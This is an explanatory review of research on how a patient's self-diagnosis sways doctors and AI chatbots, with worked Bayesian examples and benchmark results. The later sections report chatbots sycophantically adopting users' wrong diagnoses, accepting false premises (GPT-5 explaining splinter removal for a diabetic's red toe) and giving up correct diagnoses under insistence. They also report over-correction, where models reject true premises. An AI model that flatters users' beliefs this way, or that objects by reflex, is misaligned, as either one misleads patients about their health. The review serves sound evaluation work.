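A patient who names a disease may seem to be asking for its treatment. Researchers have studied this most closely in children with coughs and colds, where antibiotics usually don't help because the infection is viral. The conversation analyst Tanya Stivers studied American consultations recorded around 2000 and distinguished parents who described only symptoms from parents who offered a candidate diagnosis, such as "strep throat". According to the summary in *Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication on antibiotic prescribing for children* (Cabral, Horwood and colleagues, 2019), doctors took a candidate diagnosis to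 mean that the parent expected treatment. Parents could also apply pressure later by responding to the doctor's recommendation with silence, a question or a practical obstacle.

Doctors often misread what parents want. Cabral and colleagues cite research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics when they believed parents wanted them, but parents' actual wishes did not predict prescribing. A parent who says "I think it's strep" may only want to justify the visit, or to hear that the child isn't seriously ill.

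Cabral and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 56 consultations filmed at six general practices in England in 2013. In 15 of them, the parent opened with a diagnosis or symptom that implied a need for antibiotics, such as "chest infection". Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in two of those 15 (13%), compared with 10 of the other 41 (24%). They linked 11 of the 12 prescriptions to a specific finding, such as noises in the chest, yellow phlegm or a long fever.

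Fifteen consultations are too few to exclude a sizeable effect, the clinicians knew they were being filmed, and the reasons they gave may have been partly for the parents' benefit. Still, nothing here suggests that naming a bacterial illness led to antibiotics. Eleven parents proposed a virus, but their clinicians' agreement would have told us little, because clinicians stated or implied a viral diagnosis in 82% of all the consultations.

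A father's questions seem to have led to the twelfth prescription, although the doctor didn't adopt his theory about his daughter's illness. He had said at the start that she had had "a really bad chest infection". The doctor diagnosed an ear infection and explained that antibiotics wouldn't speed recovery. The father asked what he should do if she wasn't better after five days and mentioned that same-day appointments were hard to get. The doctor then wrote a prescription to use later if needed.

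Recordings can't show what would have happened if the same parent had said something else. *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants* (Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues, 2005) tested the effect of patients' requests by sending actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 American doctors. The actors played patients with either major depression or adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress for which the case for antidepressants is weak. They were randomly assigned to ask for the brand Paxil, ask in general terms whether a medicine might help, or make no request.

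Doctors prescribed antidepressants to 31% of the actors portraying major depression who made no request, 76% of those who made a general request and 53% of those who asked for a brand by name. For actors portraying adjustment disorder, a milder condition, the figures were 10%, 39% and 55%. The requests therefore led to doubtful prescriptions for adjustment disorder, but they also improved care for major depression. Among the actors portraying major depression, 56% of those who made no request received minimally acceptable care (an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health professional or an early follow-up visit), compared with 98% of those who made a general request.

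These effects are large and run in both directions, like the effects of adopting a self-diagnosis. But the actors asked for an antidepressant, which only implies a belief that they were depressed. Some doctors may have become convinced that the patient was depressed, while others may have doubted it and prescribed the drug anyway, and prescribing rates can't distinguish between these cases.

A much larger trial shows that advice from a chatbot can reach doctors in the same way. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered randomly selected patients at a large Chinese public hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. The experiment lasted a month and covered more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot strongly favoured tests over drugs. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservations 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics.

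The doctors' decisions changed in the same direction. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from 23%. Only 17% of them used it. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, the effect on them was about six times as large, making them 27 points less likely to receive a prescription and 16 points more likely to have a test.

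Nearly all of the change came from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, while those who stressed their own authority hardly changed. This suggests that patients passed on what they had read and some doctors acted on it, although patients may also speak up more with a doctor who seems willing to listen. It isn't clear which group did better, because Chen and colleagues can't tell how many of the missing prescriptions were unnecessary or how many of the extra tests were useful. The change in testing also doesn't show whether the doctors reached different diagnoses.

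### Irritation and threatened authority

Patients who arrive informed may lose some of the doctor's goodwill. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Currie and colleagues (2011), in which simulated patients who seemed knowledgeable received fewer unnecessary antibiotics but were treated less courteously. The doctors apparently took the patients' knowledge into account and resented it.

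The survey results in the Chinese trial were more mixed. Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied, found communication with the doctor less smooth and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Their doctors also thought these patients complied less, but found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. The samples were small, and several estimates are imprecise.

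A poor relationship between doctor and patient could also make the diagnosis less accurate. In *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?*, Schmidt, Van Gog and colleagues (2017) gave 63 family medicine residents six vignettes that presented the patient as either difficult or neutral. The residents diagnosed the difficult patients less accurately, although they spent as much time on them as on the neutral ones.

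A companion experiment, *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues, 2017), gave 74 internal medicine residents eight vignettes to diagnose. Each vignette had two versions with the same clinical facts, one with a difficult patient and one with a neutral patient, and each resident saw four of each. Average diagnostic accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for difficult patients and 0.51 for neutral ones. When asked afterwards to recall the vignettes, residents remembered more of the patient's behaviour in the difficult versions than in the neutral ones (26% against 18%) and slightly less of the clinical findings (30% against 33%).

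Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues conclude that coping with the behaviour used up attention that the residents needed for the medical facts. That's plausible, but a loss of under three percentage points in recall seems small next to the loss in accuracy. The poorer recall could also be a result of the wrong diagnoses, because the residents recalled the findings after giving their diagnosis, and someone who has settled on the wrong disease may find it harder to remember details that didn't fit.

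Proposing a diagnosis isn't disruptive behaviour, even if some doctors find it annoying. The experiments would apply if the patient argues, or if the doctor takes a polite suggestion as a challenge. They don't predict which way the doctor will err. A distracted doctor could overlook the finding that supports the patient's correct theory, or accept a wrong theory to end the consultation.

None of these experiments measured how often doctors wrongly dismiss a correct self-diagnosis. In the Chinese trial, the doctors who stressed their authority ignored a chatbot's general advice on tests and drugs, but this doesn't show that they would be the most likely to reject a correct diagnosis.

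There is a little more evidence for adoption, but for diagnosis itself the only evidence is Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues' vignette study, which gave an imprecise estimate. The nearest comparison is Meyer and colleagues' simulator study, in which the patient voiced the wrong diagnosis as his family doctor's opinion. Nobody has repeated that experiment with the patient saying "I looked it up, and I think it's an embolism." The result would show how much of the fall in correct diagnoses came from hearing a disease named and how much from trusting the colleague who named it.

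## How much should a patient's own diagnosis count as evidence?

A patient's self-diagnosis is evidence if people who have the disease are more likely to believe they have it than people who don't. The ratio of those two probabilities is a likelihood ratio, which can also be calculated for a physical sign such as a swollen leg. Researchers have estimated the ratio for self-diagnosis in a few conditions, and the results vary widely.

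### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells you how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

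*Does This Woman Have an Acute Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection?* (Bent, Nallamothu and colleagues, 2002) reviewed the evidence on diagnosing these infections from symptoms. It describes a 24-year-old woman who has burning when she urinates, has had two infections before, and thinks this one is just like the others. In five studies of women who saw a doctor with at least one urinary symptom, 48% had an infection. For women with recurrent infections, the review estimated the likelihood ratio of a self-diagnosis at 4.0.

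A probability of 48% means odds of 48 to 52, or 0.92. Multiplying by 4.0 gives odds of 3.7, which is a probability of 79%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 100 such women, 48 have an infection. The ratio of 4.0 is based on the assumption that all 48 recognise it. A quarter of the other 52, or 13 women, wrongly think they have one. So 61 women believe they are infected, and 48 of them (79%) are right.

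The figure of 4.0 comes from a single trial. In *Patient-Initiated Treatment of Uncomplicated Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections in Young Women*, Gupta, Hooton and colleagues (2001) gave antibiotics to keep at home to 172 women, mostly students, who had had at least two infections in the past year. They asked the women to compare any new symptoms with those of their earlier infections and, if they suspected another, to collect a urine sample and start treatment. The women did this 172 times in all, and 144 of the samples (84%) grew bacteria. Two smaller, earlier studies at specialist clinics confirmed 92% and 86% of suspected infections.

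The likelihood ratio is less certain than the 84%, because it also depends on how often uninfected women think they are infected. Gupta and colleagues took no samples from women who didn't suspect an infection. Bent and colleagues assumed that all of these women were uninfected, both the 64 who had noticed only mild symptoms and the 20 who had noticed none. Adding the 28 false alarms gives 112 cases without infection, a quarter of which were self-diagnoses.

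But the 48% already accounts for the woman's symptoms, so including 20 women without symptoms in the ratio counts those symptoms twice. Leaving these women out lowers the ratio to 3.3 and the final probability to 75%. It is also reasonable to count each of the 106 reports of mild symptoms instead of each woman once, which raises the ratio to 4.8. A fair rough estimate of the ratio for women like these is therefore about 4.

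### Yeast infections and worried parents

Women are much worse at recognising vaginal yeast infections. Ferris and colleagues (2002) examined 95 women with symptoms who had just bought a yeast treatment for themselves (*Over-the-counter antifungal drug misuse associated with patient-diagnosed vulvovaginal candidiasis*). About a third had only a yeast infection, 21% had a mixed infection, 19% had bacterial vaginosis (which yeast treatments don't cure) and 14% had no infection, according to the news article *One in four women mistakenly treat nonexistent yeast infections* (2003). The diagnoses the women had missed included acute salpingitis, a fallopian tube infection that needs hospital treatment, as Walling notes in *Tips from Other Journals*.

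Women whom a clinician had previously diagnosed with a yeast infection were no better at recognising one. This is surprising given Gupta and colleagues' trial, in which women relied on their memory of earlier urinary infections. Yeast infections may be harder to recognise because several vaginal conditions cause itching and discharge. The women in the trial also had recent experience and clear instructions. Outside that trial, women with recurrent urinary infections vary in how well they can diagnose themselves, according to *Patients' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Views of Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections*, a review of interview studies.

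We can't calculate a likelihood ratio for yeast infections from this study because it included only women who thought they had one. Suppose half of these self-diagnoses are right. If half of all women with such symptoms have a yeast infection, the self-diagnosis adds no information. If only a tenth do, it multiplies the odds by nine. So a chatbot can't determine how much weight to give a self-diagnosis just from how often such diagnoses are right.

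Parents' worry about a sick child shows the opposite pattern. *Systematic review and validation of prediction rules for identifying children with serious infections* (Thompson, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 35 studies, only one of them from primary care. In that study, a parent's concern that the illness was different from the child's earlier ones had a likelihood ratio of 14, and the clinician's gut feeling that something was wrong had a ratio of 23. Both were weaker evidence in settings where serious infections are more common.

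In primary care, fewer than 1% of children with an acute infection have a serious one. Starting from 1%, a parent's worry, with a likelihood ratio of 14, raises the probability to only 12%. About seven in eight of these worried parents are therefore wrong, although their worry is much stronger evidence than a patient's self-diagnosis of a urinary infection. A chatbot would still be wrong to dismiss them, because a 12% chance of a serious infection calls for an examination. It would also be wrong to tell them that the child probably has meningitis.

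### Self-diagnosis without earlier experience

Many people diagnose themselves with a condition they have not had before. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) tested how well laypeople do this. Each of 5,000 American adults read a vignette of fewer than 50 words, imagined that the patient was a close relative, and listed the three most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on 49.8% of the lists before an internet search and 54.0% afterward. The search took 12 minutes on average. Primary care doctors gave the correct diagnosis for 95.7% of the vignettes without searching.

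Before the search, participants did worst on emergencies (40.4%) and best on problems that would get better without a doctor (67.4%). This makes it risky for a chatbot to adopt self-diagnoses, because people are least reliable when a mistake is most dangerous.

Levine and Mehrotra classed 85.1% of participants as anchored on their original diagnosis, which probably overstates how firmly they held to it. The other 14.9% all went from wrong to right (9.6%) or from right to wrong (5.4%), so anyone who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another seems to have counted as anchored.

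The vignettes also leave out the main thing a patient has to offer, which is what they know from feeling the symptoms themselves. Participants read the same few words as the doctors, so the experiment tested their medical knowledge, which a chatbot has plenty of. The 50% figure is a good reason not to trust a layperson's reading of a list of symptoms, but it is weak evidence about a patient who has noticed something that isn't on the list.

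People can now diagnose themselves with a chatbot instead of a search engine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Yet the same models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full scenario directly.

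Much of the gap arose in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions. Even so, when a user reports that another chatbot diagnosed a clot, that chatbot may have worked from an incomplete description, and the user may have picked the clot from several suggestions.

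### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the air traveller with chest pain now writes, "I think it's a clot", and that the pain and the flight together put the chance of an embolism at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot has already counted the pain and the flight. What matters now is whether, among people who report those same facts, the ones with a clot are more likely to suspect it:

posterior odds = odds given the reported facts × P(belief | facts, clot) ÷ P(belief | facts, no clot)

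P means "the probability of", and the vertical bar means "given". If the traveller suspects a clot only because a web page links chest pain after a flight to clots, the belief adds no evidence, because someone with a strained muscle who read the same page would have suspected a clot too. The two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the chance of an embolism stays at 10%.

Suppose the traveller suspects a clot because one leg is swollen, but hasn't mentioned the swelling. With the hypothetical likelihood ratio of 4 for a swollen leg, the chance of a clot rises to 31%. Once the traveller describes the swelling, the chatbot should count that and stop counting the belief based on it. If it multiplies the odds by 4 for the swelling and by 4 again for the belief, it gets 64%, more than double the correct figure.

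Bent and colleagues point out a similar problem in ordinary consultations. About 5% of women without symptoms have bacteria in their urine, compared with about half of those who see a doctor with a urinary symptom. The starting probability for women at the clinic therefore already reflects much of the evidence from the symptom, which helps explain why burning on urination has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 among them.

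There is evidence that a layperson's judgement can add to the recorded facts. In a 2025 study in Melbourne, staff checking a child's vital signs also asked the parents whether they were worried that the child was getting worse. Children whose parents said yes were about four times as likely to need intensive care, according to Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat*. The association remained strong after the researchers allowed for abnormal vital signs, according to the summary in HIFA's *Caregiver concern for clinical deterioration in children* (2025), which suggests that parents notice things the measurements miss.

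This evidence has limits. Only 24,239 of the 73,845 children had a recorded answer, according to HealthDay's *caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025). A parent's worry may also have made doctors quicker to move a child to intensive care, and doctors might have noticed the same signs themselves.

Users can also count the same evidence twice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a person who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. If the person treats these examples as independent evidence, they become more confident without getting closer to the truth, even if their reasoning is otherwise perfect. With a self-diagnosis, this could become a loop if the chatbot then counts the person's confidence as further evidence. For example, a traveller who returns to the chatbot "certain"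 of a clot may be certain only because of its last reply.

### Asking what the belief rests on

A patient who says "I think it's a clot" may have read a web page or may have a swollen leg, and the chatbot can't tell which without asking. If it doesn't ask, it has to give every such statement the same moderate weight, which is too much when the belief comes from a web page and too little when it comes from a swollen leg. The chatbot should ask what the belief is based on and weigh that evidence instead of the belief itself.

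Some of the reasons users give for a self-diagnosis contain new facts, such as a sensation they hadn't mentioned, a clot in a parent or sibling, or an earlier episode, especially one that a test confirmed. "It feels just like last time" should count for more with a urinary infection than with a yeast infection. If the belief came from a website or another chatbot, finding out what the user typed in is more useful than treating the result as a second opinion.

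A parent may be unable to say why this fever seems different from the last one, but in primary care that feeling still had a likelihood ratio of 14. The chatbot should therefore not treat a belief as worthless just because the user can't explain it.

The best evidence for asking patients about their own theory is indirect. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information. Those four were 27.6% more accurate on average at including the right diagnosis in a list of five. The researchers could check this only for the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. The four versions also focused on symptoms, so the experiment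 can't show how much a question about the user's own theory would add.

### Is every shift towards the user's belief an error?

Many evaluations of chatbots assume that a patient's own diagnosis is not evidence. Manoranjan and colleagues, whose simulated patients add no clinical facts, count any shift towards the patient's belief as sycophancy. The beliefs in their experiment carry no information, because the researchers chose them. But the model can't distinguish them from real patients' beliefs, which often do carry some information, so a small shift can be reasonable.

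Whether a patient's own diagnosis should change the leading diagnosis depends on how likely each condition seemed beforehand. Suppose a chatbot gives muscle strain a 60% chance, embolism 20% and everything else 20%, and the traveller then says it's a clot. Assume that people without an embolism are equally likely to suspect a clot whatever condition they have. If the traveller's belief has a likelihood ratio of 2, embolism rises to 33% and strain remains the leading diagnosis at 50%. If the ratio is 4, embolism rises to 50% and becomes the leading diagnosis, while strain falls to 38%.

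Strain started out three times as likely as embolism, so the patient's belief should change the leading diagnosis only if its likelihood ratio is above 3. If embolism had started at 1%, the ratio would have to be about 60, far higher than any researchers have found for a self-diagnosis. A made-up disease starts at zero, so no ratio can justify adopting it. Counting every change of leading diagnosis as an error is therefore fair when the patient's idea is far-fetched, but doubtful when it was already a close second.

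A patient who repeats their self-diagnosis without adding new information gives the chatbot almost no further reason to change its assessment. A chatbot that holds firm at first and gives in on the third attempt is much harder to defend than one that shifts slightly when it first hears the self-diagnosis.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to measure how much of a model's shift towards a user's opinion is justified in *BASIL*. They ask the model how likely a hypothesis is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true or false. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the conclusion the model should reach from these estimates, and compare it with the conclusion the model states. They also present the same opinion as either the user's or an unnamed third party's, and count any extra shift when it is the user's as sycophancy.

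The tasks were predicting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The third-party comparison would need adjusting for medicine, where a patient's opinion should often count for more than a bystander's because the patient has felt the symptoms.

An evaluation that penalises every change of answer can also reward a model for keeping its answer when it should change it. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions, half of which the model had initially answered wrongly, and in those cases the user's suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet, so Opus's apparent resistance to sycophancy may partly be a reluctance to change its answer at all. A fairer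 medical test would give some of the simulated patients a good reason for their belief, which they reveal only when asked, and measure whether the chatbot asks and how much its answer changes after it is told the reason.

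## What happens when a user's first message contains a wrong diagnosis?

Most researchers who test chatbots on self-diagnosis write a wrong diagnosis into the simulated patient's first message and give the patient no good reason for believing it. They then measure how much worse the chatbot's answers become. The better tests also run each case without the wrong diagnosis, for comparison.

### Early tests

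Koopman and Zuccon (2023), in *Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear*, asked ChatGPT 100 yes-or-no questions about treatments, such as whether drinking vinegar dissolves a stuck fish bone. It got 80% right. When they reworded the questions as negatives ("X can't treat Y?"), accuracy fell to 56%, though scoring may explain part of the fall, because "no" in reply to a negative question can also mean "no, it can't". For 35 of the questions, they also pasted in a web page arguing for or against the treatment. Accuracy was then 63%, and when the page changed ChatGPT's answer, the new answer was wrong 68% of the time. The pages contained somebody else's claim about a treatment, which is quite different from a user's belief about their own illness.

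In *Language models are susceptible to incorrect patient self-diagnosis in medical applications*, Ziaei and Schmidgall (2023) added a sentence to each of 400 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical licensing questions. The sentence stated that the patient, relying on various medical sources, was convinced of a particular answer, which the researchers picked at random from the wrong options. Accuracy fell from 53% to 37% for GPT-3.5, from 45% to 26% for Google's PaLM and from 36% to 26% for Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 went from 75% to 73%, which could easily be chance.

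The added sentence doesn't sound much like something a patient would say. In the paper's example, the model has to pick the likely effect of a man using a decongestant spray several times a day for weeks. The right answer is persistent congestion, but the patient is convinced that "the correct answer" is permanent loss of smell. That isn't a diagnosis, and a model could treat the sentence as a hint about the exam. The starting scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also identical to the ones the paper cites for a different medical test, so the exact size of their drops in score is doubtful.

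### A patient who argues for the wrong diagnosis

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) used a conversation instead of a single sentence. GPT-4o mini played the patient in 1,273 MedQA cases, each with one right and three wrong options.

Suppose the air traveller were one of these cases. The exam question would describe a 45-year-old who lifted a heavy suitcase, took a long flight two days ago, and now has a sore calf, a pulse of 105 and chest pain when breathing in. The options would be pulmonary embolism (the right answer), muscle strain, pneumonia, and inflammation around the heart.

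GPT-4o mini first rates how plausible but misleading each wrong option would be as a patient's explanation. Muscle strain scores highest, so it becomes the patient's belief. A neutral version of the simulated patient reports everything evenly. A biased version believes in the muscle strain, talks at length about the suitcase, and mentions the calf but blames the cramped seat. Its instructions forbid it to invent clinical facts or leave out relevant ones.

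The model under test never receives the exam text. It talks with the patient for three rounds, during which the biased patient sticks to the diagnosis of muscle strain. The model then chooses one of the four options based on the whole conversation. Embolism is the correct answer. Muscle strain counts as an error that matches the patient's belief, and either of the other two options counts as an unrelated error.

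The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 7.0 |
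| o1-mini | 87.2 | 85.1 | 2.1 |

Zuo and colleagues set out to test the first six models. The seventh, o1-mini, is an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and they included it mainly as part of a remedy.

Conversation alone did little to lower the models' scores. With the neutral patient, each of the six models scored within six points of its result on the written exam question. The simulated patient wasn't allowed to leave out important information, though real people often did in Bean and colleagues' trial. The drops in the table therefore come from how the biased patient presented the facts.

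The biased patient both states a wrong diagnosis and stresses the facts that fit it. Either could mislead a model, and it isn't clear which did. To separate them, the researchers would have needed two more versions of the patient, one who names the muscle strain but reports the facts evenly and one who dwells on the suitcase without naming any diagnosis. Ziaei and Schmidgall's sentence states a belief without changing the emphasis, and it lowered GPT-3.5's score by only 16 points. But they used an earlier version of the model, chose the wrong answers at random and didn't include a conversation, so the difference between 16 and 39 points doesn't measure the effect of emphasis.

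Zuo and colleagues call their simulated patient a stress test and say it may overstate the problem in ordinary consultations, where people are usually less single-minded. The simulated patient also used textbook phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". The paper appeared in June 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024. The stronger models lost much less accuracy than the weaker ones, so the 39-point fall in accuracy is a poor guide to how the models people use now would perform.

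The simulated patient's belief was also always wrong, so the test can't show how often the models would dismiss a correct one.

### Did the models adopt the patient's diagnosis?

The biased patient made the models less accurate. To see which wrong answers the models gave instead, Zuo and colleagues measured the share of errors that matched the patient's belief. It ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers compare this with the one third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options.

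One third is probably too low for that comparison. The researchers picked the most tempting wrong option, so the models may well have favoured it with the neutral patient too. The paper doesn't report how often they chose it in that case.

With the biased patient, who suggested a wrong diagnosis, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75% of cases wrong. Of those errors, 81% matched the patient's suggestion, so the model gave the patient's diagnosis in about 61% of all cases. With the neutral patient, it got only 36% of cases wrong. Even if all of those errors had been the same diagnosis the biased patient suggested, the suggestion would have raised that diagnosis's share by at least 25 percentage points. Random guessing would also produce 25% accuracy, but it would match the patient's diagnosis only a quarter of the time.

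The result for Gemini 1.5 Pro is ambiguous. It chose the biased patient's diagnosis in about 16% of all cases. If that diagnosis made up a third of its errors with the neutral patient, the model chose it in 9% of all cases with that patient, and the seven-point increase accounts for all of its lost accuracy. If it made up half of those errors, the model chose it in nearly 14% of cases, and about two-thirds of the lost accuracy was due to other wrong diagnoses, which would mean the biased patient mostly confused the model rather than persuading it.

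Accuracy scores can also miss cases where a model adopts a patient's belief. Suppose a model would have wrongly diagnosed the traveller with pneumonia, but after hearing the traveller's theory it chooses muscle strain, which is also wrong. The model has adopted the self-diagnosis, but its accuracy is unchanged.

### Tests of newer models

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 85 cases. The models could question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns and then had to name the diagnosis without a list of options.

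Average accuracy fell by 5.9 points when the patient partly misunderstood their condition and by 10.3 points when the patient was in complete denial. These falls are about as large as those of the best 2024 models in Zuo and colleagues' study, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. A patient who misunderstands or denies an illness hasn't necessarily proposed a different diagnosis.

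The results for individual models are also noisy. A single case changes a model's accuracy by 1.2 points, and Claude's accuracy rose by seven points when the patient was merely vague. Of the five drops in accuracy for partial misunderstanding, only DeepSeek V3.2's was statistically significant.

Patients who made up or distorted facts caused a far larger fall, averaging 22.4 points. In one case the patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, stiff muscles and confusion. The simulated patient, who was also in denial, invented a pounding headache and neck pain, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Claude asked what medicines the patient was taking, learned about the antipsychotic haloperidol, and got the diagnosis right.

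Few real patients invent symptoms outright, but someone who has read about meningitis may describe an ordinary stiff neck in a way that fits it. The belief then affects what the chatbot is told. As in Meyer and colleagues' simulator, the way to avoid the wrong diagnosis was to ask a question that the favoured diagnosis gave no reason to ask.

Manoranjan and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, but their patients state a belief only after the model has ranked its diagnoses.

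### Questions that take the diagnosis for granted

Many users imply a self-diagnosis by asking how to treat it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin and has stubbed her toe, which is now red. She thinks there is a splinter in it and asks how best to take it out. A red, injured toe in someone with diabetes needs urgent examination because it can quickly become infected. GPT-5 told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to do it.

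Sambara and colleagues took questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public. They used GPT-5 to find 1,103 in which the clinician had corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. They gave 100 of these to five models and scored whether each answer corrected at least one false assumption and whether it still provided what the user had asked for, such as instructions for removing a splinter.

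GPT-5 corrected an assumption in 88% of its answers but went along with the question in 73%, so it must have done both in at least 61%. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected an assumption in 78% and went along with the question in 60%. The corrections could also be easy to miss. Doctors reviewed ten GPT-5 answers that contained one, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. The doctors also noticed that when a question assumed a particular diagnosis, such as lymphoma, the models anchored on it and discussed that disease without first asking about the wider symptoms.

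Scoring corrections this way measures whether an answer would help someone act on a mistaken belief, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. But the questions have no versions without the false assumptions, so a failure to correct one could come from either ignorance or agreement. Sambara and colleagues partly separated the two by giving the models a list of the false assumptions in each question. Claude still accepted false assumptions in 33% of the questions and GPT-5 in 60%, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

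An answer that tells the woman to go to hospital still fails if it also describes how to remove a splinter. That strict scoring seems right in her case, but for a milder problem, a warning followed by instructions might be good advice. The false assumptions also involve unsafe diets and unanswerable questions about the future, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots adopt a self-diagnosis.

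*Cancer-Myth*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, tested models on 585 questions from imagined cancer patients, each containing a false premise. The researchers wrote the questions with the help of language models and had doctors check them. No model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the false premise more than 43% of the time. In the paper's first version (2025), older models did worst on premises such as the belief that advanced cancer can't be treated. Most of these patients already have a diagnosis and are wrong about what follows from it, so the study mostly doesn't test how models respond to a wrong diagnosis. The researchers also selected questions that models found hard, so models would presumably correct a larger share of the false premises in ordinary questions.

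How firmly the user states the belief also affects whether a chatbot challenges it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested several models on about 13,000 claims, each worded in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with evidence. About 15% of the claims came from a set on health. Models that reasoned before answering, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article. The higher range is weak evidence of how chatbots respond to patients, who seldom ask for such articles.

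Letting the models reason raised their overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points. This seems a small gain, given that the reasoning model o1-mini was barely affected by Zuo and colleagues' biased patient. The difference may be due to the tasks. A model that has to pick one of four diagnoses can't agree with the patient's wrong one and still be correct, whereas a model writing freely may treat the user's claim as something to support. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined a sample of 240 answers that backed false claims and found that 43% left out contrary evidence, picked favourable evidence or misrepresented facts.

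### The cost of correcting too much

A chatbot can score well at catching false premises by objecting to every question. Zhu and colleagues checked for this with 150 cancer questions that doctors had confirmed were free of false premises. When told to be on guard, a model could correct 80% of the false premises in the main set, but it also wrongly reported false premises in 41% of the sound questions.

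Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same trade-off across several methods and models, and traced it to the models' poor fact-checking. They asked models to judge individual premises from the *Cancer-Myth* questions. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false premises but also 69% of the true ones. The models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. That would often include a patient's self-diagnosis, because no website can confirm what is wrong with a particular person.

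How much this matters depends on how often users are wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions to chatbots, on all subjects, and judged that about 13 contained a false premise. At that rate, simply answering the question gave better results overall than any method of checking for false premises, although they expect false premises to be more common in medicine. If each of those 100 questions had a single premise and Gemini 3 Flash classified them as it did the cancer premises, it would reject about 60 true premises along with 12 or 13 false ones.

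## Do chatbots give up a correct diagnosis when the user insists?

They often do, though the rate varies widely between models. In the most detailed test, when a simulated patient insisted on a similar but wrong diagnosis, models gave up from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of their correct diagnoses.

Here the model assesses the case before the patient offers a theory, unlike in the tests where the first message contains a wrong diagnosis. The patient then pushes back, as when the air traveller replies to a warning about a clot with "No, I'm sure it's just muscular."

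### A test with graded beliefs

Manoranjan and colleagues took 527 cases from the MedQA exam questions and 864 from DiagnosisArena, a harder collection of case reports. They rewrote all 1,391 in the first person and left out patients who couldn't have described their own illness, such as young children and unconscious people. After the tested model ranked five possible diagnoses, a second model, playing the patient, objected three times without adding symptoms, and the tested model gave a new ranking after each objection.

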